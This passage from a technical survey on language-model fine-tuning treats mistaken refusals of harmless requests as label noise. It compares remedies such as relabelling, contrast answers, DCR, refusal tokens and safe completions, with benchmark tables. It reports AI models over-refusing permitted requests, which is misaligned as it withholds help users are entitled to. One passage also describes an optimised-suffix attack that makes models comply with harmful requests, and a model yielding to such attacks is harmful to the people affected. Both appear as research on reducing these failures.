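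On a typical refusal, this method would probably keep the opening and drop much of the stock phrase after it. Training on refusals in the first part of the data would make "I'm" much more probable, while the words that follow were already easy to predict. The method would therefore keep the token that matters most for the decision to refuse, whether or not the refusal is correct. If a rare kind of refusal were missing from the first part, its opening might not improve enough to be kept.

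### When ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

Zhu and colleagues' bounds on excess error imply that *noise-ignorant* training, which treats every recorded label as correct, has a worst-case error close to the lowest that any method can achieve from the noisy data alone. This seems to make all the methods above unnecessary.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that methods designed for label noise often do much better than ordinary training when a deep network learns both its features and its classifier from noisy labels. They therefore recommend fitting only a simple classifier to features learned without those labels.

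On a 100-class image set with human labelling errors, this simple method reached 83.2% accuracy, against 73.8% for the best of four specialised methods. On the noisiest labels of a ten-class set, one specialised method did slightly better, with 96.3% against 95.7%. The simple classifier used features from DINOv2, a powerful vision model, so the comparison reflects more than how well each method handles noise.

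The language-model equivalent would be to freeze the pretrained model and train a small classifier on its activations to decide when to refuse. Cao and colleagues' probes suggest those activations contain enough information to recognise many harmful requests. The classifier would have little capacity to memorise stray refusals, but it would still learn any mistake common among similar requests.

The theory also scores a model only on its most probable decision. By this measure, a model that refuses 3% of harmless requests when sampled is as good as one that never refuses them, so the theory doesn't show that forward correction is useless. And forward correction uses the noise rate, which the theorem assumes the learner does not have.

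The theorem also doesn't mean that errors in fine-tuning data are harmless. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* advises against unnecessary fine-tuning when developers cannot guarantee the quality of their data, and this advice makes sense whatever loss the training uses.

### Testing the remedies on refusals

No published experiment seems to apply these noise-robust losses to refusal data and then measure safety, over-refusal and capability together. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) comes fairly close. It sets limits on the probability of refusal for each training example, low for safe prompts and high for unsafe ones, instead of adding one fixed penalty. With Llama 2 7B, the fixed penalty suppressed refusals of safe prompts too strongly and left refusals of unsafe prompts too weak. The model trained with per-example limits refused 99.8% of prompts in the safety test, but its responses won only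 45.0% of comparisons with the original model's on ordinary instructions. A variant relaxes limits that are hard to meet, which might help with mislabelled prompts. However, the method depends on knowing which prompts are safe, which is uncertain when refusal data is noisy.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compares methods for preserving safety during further training, and reports successful attacks, refusals of safe prompts and performance on the new task. Models trained with DER and Lisa, two methods that used extra safety data, refused more safe prompts than those trained with LwF, a difference that a test of safety alone would not have shown.

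A direct test of noise-robust training would need refusals whose status the researchers know in advance. They could build a training set like this:

| Requests | Number | Recorded responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20,000 | 3% refusals, placed at random |
| Harmless questions about medicine doses | 250 | 80% refusals |
| Harmful, of common kinds | 980 | All refusals |
| Harmful, of one rare kind | 20 | All refusals |

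One version of the data would use template refusals and another would use specific ones. The researchers would train on each version with cross-entropy, forward correction, generalised cross-entropy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning and small-loss selection, and compare the results with a model trained on corrected data. They would need to repeat the runs with different random seeds. They would also need to start from both a base model and a safety-trained one, because the initial probability of refusing strongly affects several of the methods.

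The main measurement would be the refusal rate in sampled responses to new requests from each row. Mathematics tests would measure any loss of capability, with refusals reported separately from wrong answers. Sampling the cross-entropy model at a temperature of 0.3 would test whether generalised cross-entropy has any benefit that a change in decoding doesn't provide.

The measured effect of a loss also depends on the length of training. If the model answers the rare harmful requests at first and refuses them later, the loss has only delayed learning. Questions about doses also need checking late in training, because the calculation above predicts that a model trained with generalised cross-entropy will eventually refuse them 99% of the time, even if the loss may seem to reduce these mistaken refusals early on.

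## Changing the refusal data

If nearly all the questions about medicine doses in the fine-tuning data are paired with refusals, a noise-robust loss cannot identify those refusals as errors. Someone who knows that the developer permits these questions has to change the data.

### Correcting wrong labels

Suppose again that 500 questions about doses have mistaken refusals and 20 have answers. A reviewer would have to correct 241 refusals to make answers the majority. Correcting only 25 would leave refusals on 91% of the questions, and a model that follows the majority would still refuse. Scattered mistakes are easier to repair, because most similar requests already have answers.

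Checking every example takes a lot of work, so auditors try to narrow the search. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 response pairs in which people marked the response they preferred. These labels are preferences rather than refusal targets, but they can be wrong in a similar way, for example when someone marks the worse response.

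For each pair $i$, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They showed each neighbour $j$ to a language model as a worked example and measured how much it changed the log-probability of the recorded choice:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt with both responses and $y_i$ is the recorded preference. A strongly negative value suggests that the two labels contradict each other. Song and colleagues flagged pairs with extreme average values, matched each with its most contradictory neighbour, and had a second model judge both.

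Confirmed errors were 2.2 times as common among flagged pairs as among randomly chosen ones. Flipping or dropping flagged labels before preference training raised the model's agreement with the test labels by 0.5% to 0.6% overall, and by 3.1% to 3.5% on test pairs whose labels the audit had corrected. The method also protects pairs with unusual prompts from deletion. A similar rule for refusals could keep the rare correct refusals that small-loss selection tends to discard.

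These gains fit the noise account, since the audit flags labels that contradict their neighbours. It would probably miss most of the 500 consistent refusals about doses. But it might flag one of the 20 answers, and a judge who knew the policy would then see that the neighbouring refusal was the mistake.

The judge's standard matters as much as the search. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) relabels three existing safety datasets because its criteria differ from theirs. A "harmless" label also doesn't show that a response is correct, since a needless refusal would pass a check for harm but fail one for helpfulness. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) ran a classifier on the harmless responses in BeaverTails, a large safety dataset, and the classifier marked 19% of them as unhelpful.

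### Adding answers to similar requests

Developers can also keep the existing labels and add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, each paired with an answer. In the earlier invented dataset, 100 harmless requests and 400 harmful ones contained violent-sounding words. The table shows the effect of adding 400 more harmless requests with such words, all answered. The last four rows compare a learner that detects only the wording with one that also detects whether the violence is aimed at a person, with 75% accuracy.

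| | Original data | With 400 more answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to violent-sounding requests | 100 | 500 |
| Refusals of violent-sounding requests | 400 | 400 |
| Refusal share among these requests | 80% | 44% |
| Refusal share in the whole dataset | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Look-alikes refused, wording only | 100% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered, wording only | 0% | 100% |
| Look-alikes refused, with the second feature | 100% | 25% |
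| Harmful requests answered, with the second feature | 0% | 25% |

The added answers replace one failure with a worse one for the learner that detects only wording. They help the other learner because its second feature now affects its decisions. That feature had to be right more than 80% of the time to change a decision with the original data, but 56% is enough with the added answers. The refusal share of the whole dataset hardly changes, so one could not predict these effects from it.

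CoCoNot is a public dataset of about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 answered "contrast" requests. The refusals cover unsafe requests and questions that are incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. The contrast requests resemble these but deserve an answer. *Refusal Tokens* fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraChat, a set of general conversations, with and without CoCoNot. The last column shows the average score on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

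| Training data | Contrast requests refused | Unsafe requests refused | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 1.3% | 55.2% | 61.94 |
| With refusals | 31.8% | 99.2% | 61.48 |
| With refusals and contrast answers | 18.2% | 99.2% | 61.56 |

Including one answer for every ten refusals in the fine-tuning data removed over 40% of the model's mistaken refusals without making it less safe. The improvement did not require correcting any labels, so it is better evidence that the model had learned too broad a rule than that the training refusals were noise.

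Another experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The researchers added correct refusals of questions about events after the model's training data ended. The refusal rate on ordinary trivia questions then rose from about 0% to about 15%. Adding one answerable question about dated events for each refusal prevented the increase.

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a much larger set of harmless requests that sound harmful. One language model wrote candidate requests, a second judged whether they really were harmful, and a pool of other models tried to answer them. The researchers kept a request only if at least one model refused it and a final check found it harmless. The training responses distinguish the safe and unsafe readings of the request, answer the safe one in detail, and explain the risks of the unsafe one.

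FalseReject fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from its own dataset. The general examples came from either Tülu 3 or OpenThoughts, a collection of long reasoning examples. The table counts a partial answer that avoids harmful content as a success on both harmful requests (AdvBench) and harmless requests that resemble them (OR-Bench).

| Model and general data | FalseReject added | AdvBench | OR-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
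|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Tülu 3 | No | 100.0 | 44.6 | 52.2 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, Tülu 3 | Yes | 100.0 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenThoughts | No | 17.1 | 98.3 | 66.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenThoughts | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Tülu 3 | No | 100.0 | 53.3 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Tülu 3 | Yes | 100.0 | 77.5 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, OpenThoughts | No | 32.3 | 97.8 | 76.1 | 91.9 |
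| Qwen-2.5-7B, OpenThoughts | Yes | 100.0 | 99.9 | 75.1 | 90.9 |

Over-refusal fell when the general data was Tülu 3, and capability changed little. With OpenThoughts, adding FalseReject raised Llama's score on harmful requests from 17.1% to 100%, which is more surprising because FalseReject's responses avoid outright refusal. If only the recorded decision mattered, more examples of answering would probably not have made the model safer. The models seem to have learned from the reasoning about safe and unsafe readings, much as models learned from the explanations in Kim and Kim's rationale-only refusals.

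### Teaching the difference first

Adding answers relies on the model learning, during ordinary fine-tuning, what separates requests about weeds from requests about people. In March 2026, Lu and colleagues proposed teaching that difference before the model sees any refusals. Their method, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), uses 250 look-alike requests from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. A contrastive loss makes the model's internal representations of requests within each group more similar and pushes the two groups apart, with the strongest push on the pairs hardest to separate.

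The loss acts on a middle layer, and the later layers stay frozen. A second, very small loss term helps preserve general ability. The model then goes through the usual safety fine-tuning.

The reasoning builds on Lu and colleagues' earlier finding that refusals spread between requests with similar gradients. Let $h_x$ be the middle-layer representation of request $x$. Under several assumptions about the later layers, they prove that the gradient similarity satisfies

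$$\|K(x',x)\|_F \le c\,h_{x'}^{\top} Q\,h_x + \Delta,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $Q$ is a matrix that weights the directions of the representation, and $\Delta$ is a small approximation error. Pushing the representations apart lowers the right-hand side. That limits how large the similarity can be, but does not prove that it falls. Lu and colleagues therefore measured it on 25 requests of each kind, and the similarity between harmful requests and look-alikes fell substantially.

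The table compares ordinary safety fine-tuning, the same training with XSTest look-alikes added, and DCR. The first five result columns show the percentage of look-alikes that the model answered. "Safe" is the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests, and "Quality" is how often a judge preferred the model's responses over those from ordinary training.

| Model | Training | XSTest | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safe | MMLU | Quality |
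|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 73 | 88 | 72 | 75 | 75 | 72 | 59 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Look-alikes added | 75 | 90 | 69 | 76 | 75 | 77 | 59 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DCR | 98 | 98 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 81 | 58 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 66 | 87 | 34 | 87 | 80 | 95 | 71 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Look-alikes added | 74 | 89 | 53 | 85 | 83 | 95 | 72 | 49.9 |
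| Qwen2.5-7B | DCR | 93 | 96 | 71 | 94 | 91 | 94 | 70 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 79 | 94 | 59 | 89 | 85 | 93 | 61 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Look-alikes added | 84 | 96 | 59 | 87 | 85 | 91 | 60 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | DCR | 93 | 99 | 85 | 92 | 90 | 91 | 59 | 46.0 |

The XSTest column is the least informative, because DCR's training used those prompts. The gains on the other four tests are convincing, especially on OR-Bench, where Llama went from answering 59% of the look-alikes to 85%. Adding look-alikes to the fine-tuning data alone helped much less. XSTest has only 250 of them, compared with 1,000 refusals in the data, so refusals may still have outnumbered answers among similar requests. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so they may have missed some with other wording.

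DCR also reduced Llama's accuracy on two science tests, from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA and from 56% to 51% on the harder part of ARC. The tests compared the probabilities of the answer options, so new refusals cannot explain these losses. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the same part of ARC rose from 51% to 59%.

Two methods that adjust refusal-related activations in an already trained model sometimes matched DCR's compliance. Qwen2.5-7B answered the same share of OR-Bench prompts with one of them, Surgical, as with DCR, but the judge preferred the Surgical responses only 35.7% of the time.

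DCR leaves every fine-tuning label unchanged, so a transition matrix for the refusal data would be the same with and without it. DCR's success fits both accounts only if, in the noise account, what counts as an error depends on what the model treats as similar. DCR also depends on outside information, because someone had to sort the 750 requests into harmful and harmless.

### Keeping conflicting examples apart

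CRaFT removed many similar examples with opposite targets. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (April 2026), Xue, Wang and colleagues tried keeping such examples in separate training batches instead. They looked for pairs of examples with very similar text and had a language model check both. If one was wrong, they deleted it. If both were right, they assigned them to different batches, and they reviewed the assignments periodically during training.

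The experiments used question-answering data, not refusals. The table shows accuracy.

| Method | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 82.3 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 83.6 |
| Deletion | 83.8 | 85.9 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Separate batches | 84.5 | 86.6 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| Both | 85.1 | 87.2 | 84.3 | 86.5 |

Separate batches did better than deletion by about 0.7 points on each of the four models, probably because deletion also throws away useful examples.

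It is less clear why separation should help at all. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of two conflicting examples. One step of size $\eta$ on both changes the parameters by $-\eta(g_1+g_2)$. Two separate steps change them by approximately

$$-\eta(g_1+g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\,g_1,$$

where $H_2$ is the curvature of the second example's loss. For small steps the two results are nearly the same, so the benefit probably depends on large steps or on how the optimiser rescales gradients. The labels' proportions don't change either, so label-noise theory offers no reason to expect an improvement.

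DCR does the reverse and includes both harmful requests and look-alikes in each batch. Its loss compares the two directly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning scores each example separately, so both approaches could be right. Testing separate batches on refusals would require measuring both harmful compliance and over-refusal, since a model could improve on one by getting worse on the other.

### Marking refusals so that their rate can change later

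The scheme in *Refusal Tokens*, which marks the start of each training response as a refusal or an answer, also lets developers adjust the refusal rate after training. The developer chooses a threshold $T$, and the model begins with the refusal marker when

$$P(\text{refusal marker} \mid x) > T.$$

The label space now contains the two decisions that label-noise theory assumes, so forward correction could be applied to the marker alone. Using a separate marker for each of CoCoNot's five kinds of refusal gives six classes.

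The single marker cut refusals of answerable CoCoNot requests from 18.2% to 13.3% when used with contrast answers, even without a special threshold. Without contrast answers, refusals rose from 31.8% to 32.9%. The general score stayed close to 62 with contrast answers and was about 61 without them.

Using a separate marker for each kind of refusal gives finer control than using a single marker. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two kinds of refusal that the model often missed raised their rates from about 85% to 90% and 94%, while the rate of refusing answerable requests stayed near 12%. Lowering the single marker's threshold to 0.1 raised that rate to 22.8%.

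The response doesn't always match the marker. In 46 of the 323 cases where the model produced the answering marker, a judge classed the response as a refusal. Some responses with the refusal marker gave a disclaimer and then answered.

A threshold can remove scattered errors. If random mistakes give harmless requests a 3% chance of the refusal marker, any threshold above 3% removes them. If harmless look-alikes have a probability of 80% and harmful requests nearly 100%, a threshold of 90% separates them. But if the model gives both kinds 80%, no threshold can separate them. A threshold also can't remove a consistent mistake about medicine doses, because the marker's probability would be close to 100%. Markers let a developer change the refusal rate without retraining, but they can't correct a wrong rule the model has learned.

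### Replacing the decision with a graded response

For some requests, neither a full answer nor a refusal is a good response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives two versions of a question about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded version and refused the more suspicious one, although both asked for the same information.

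Their alternative, *safe completion*, judges the response instead of the user's intent. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, limited guidance without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response by

$$r = h \times s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness can include a clear explanation of why the model won't do something. With invented scores, a dangerous answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0$ earns 0, a bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.1, and safe general guidance with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.6.

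The label space therefore grows from two decisions to three kinds of response, and then to a continuous score. A small error in that score does less damage than a flipped label. If the grader rates the guidance 0.5 for helpfulness instead of 0.6, the guidance still gets a much higher reward than the bare refusal, but a large error can still reward the wrong response.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer than the refusal model on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. Among safe responses, its helpfulness scores were slightly higher on harmless and unclear requests and more than one point higher, on a four-point scale, on malicious ones. Part of the gain on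 malicious requests comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

In a separate test, people rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the other model. These raters found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The main experiments do not test mathematics or general knowledge, so they do not show how the method affects capability. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously keeps the boundary between answering and refusing, but adds explanations and alternatives to refusals.

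These results only partly fit the noise account, because the old refusals may have been correct under the old policy. OpenAI also changed its policy for requests about wrongdoing. The new policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, so refusing to give one could now be a mistake even if it was correct before. The model still learns a rule, but the rule now includes how much detail to give.

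### When ordinary examples weaken refusal

Cao and colleagues' experiments showed that ordinary examples can also weaken refusals. In *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues traced weakened safety to particular examples in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. They computed a compressed gradient for each example and compared it with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients matched most closely and trained four models on the rest.

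The table gives averages over three training runs. The attack adds a string of characters, optimised to make the model comply, to each harmful request.

| Model | Attack success, all data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by gradient | Look-alikes refused, all data | Look-alikes refused, gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 37.0 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 30.3 | 70.9 | 67.1 |
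| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 49.5 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 68.6 | 66.5 |

The gradient filter made every model harder to attack without clearly changing over-refusal. Capability stayed broadly similar. For example, the largest model's GSM8K score fell from 68.5 to 67.5, and its score on a harder version of MMLU rose from 29.3 to 31.6. Removing the examples that a language-model judge rated least safe worked less well for all four models.

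Many of the removed examples, such as Python error messages and arithmetic word problems, were not mislabelled in the ordinary sense. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may strengthen a model's tendency to comply immediately, but stress that these patterns don't establish a cause.

The filter also removed about 40% of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two of Tülu 3's safety datasets. One removed example was a bare refusal of a request about illegal pornography, while a retained one declined to help with dogfighting and suggested legal activities with dogs. A matching gradient is therefore not evidence that a label is wrong. Researchers could use the same method to look for refusals that cause over-refusal, by comparing their gradients with those of mistaken refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A person would still have to decide which of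 the refusals found this way to keep.

### When annotators disagree

Correcting the data requires knowing which responses are right, and qualified judges often disagree. Song and colleagues also used language-model judges to confirm errors in the HH-RLHF test set. Aligned models (ones already trained to behave as people intend) disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors, and on 87% to 95% of those confirmed by all three judges. Requiring unanimity therefore seems to pick out clearer mistakes, but it leaves labels uncorrected when the judges disagree.

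People's intentions are hard to label too. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is fairly subjective whether a request such as "exploit this buffer overflow" is malicious, and that their classifier tends to assume the worst. The people who rated their models judged harm for themselves and did not see OpenAI's policy. A rater could therefore label a response unsafe even though it was safe under that policy, without either label being a mistake.

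Some datasets leave out the difficult cases. For the FalseReject test set, Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept requests that annotators considered sensitive but safe to answer with enough context. That makes the test clearer, but it provides little information about requests people cannot agree on.

In the earlier example, 55 of 100 annotators favoured refusing a question about objects used in self-harm. If the developer labels every copy of the question with a refusal, that overrules the other 45. Keeping the labels in their original proportions trains the model to refuse 55% of the time, so two users with the same question may get different responses. If the developer drops the question from the data, the model will still have to respond when someone asks it, and its decision will depend on how the developer labelled similar requests. A partial answer might satisfy people on both sides, but the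 developer would have to decide how much detail to include, and some of the 55 would still consider any answer unsafe.
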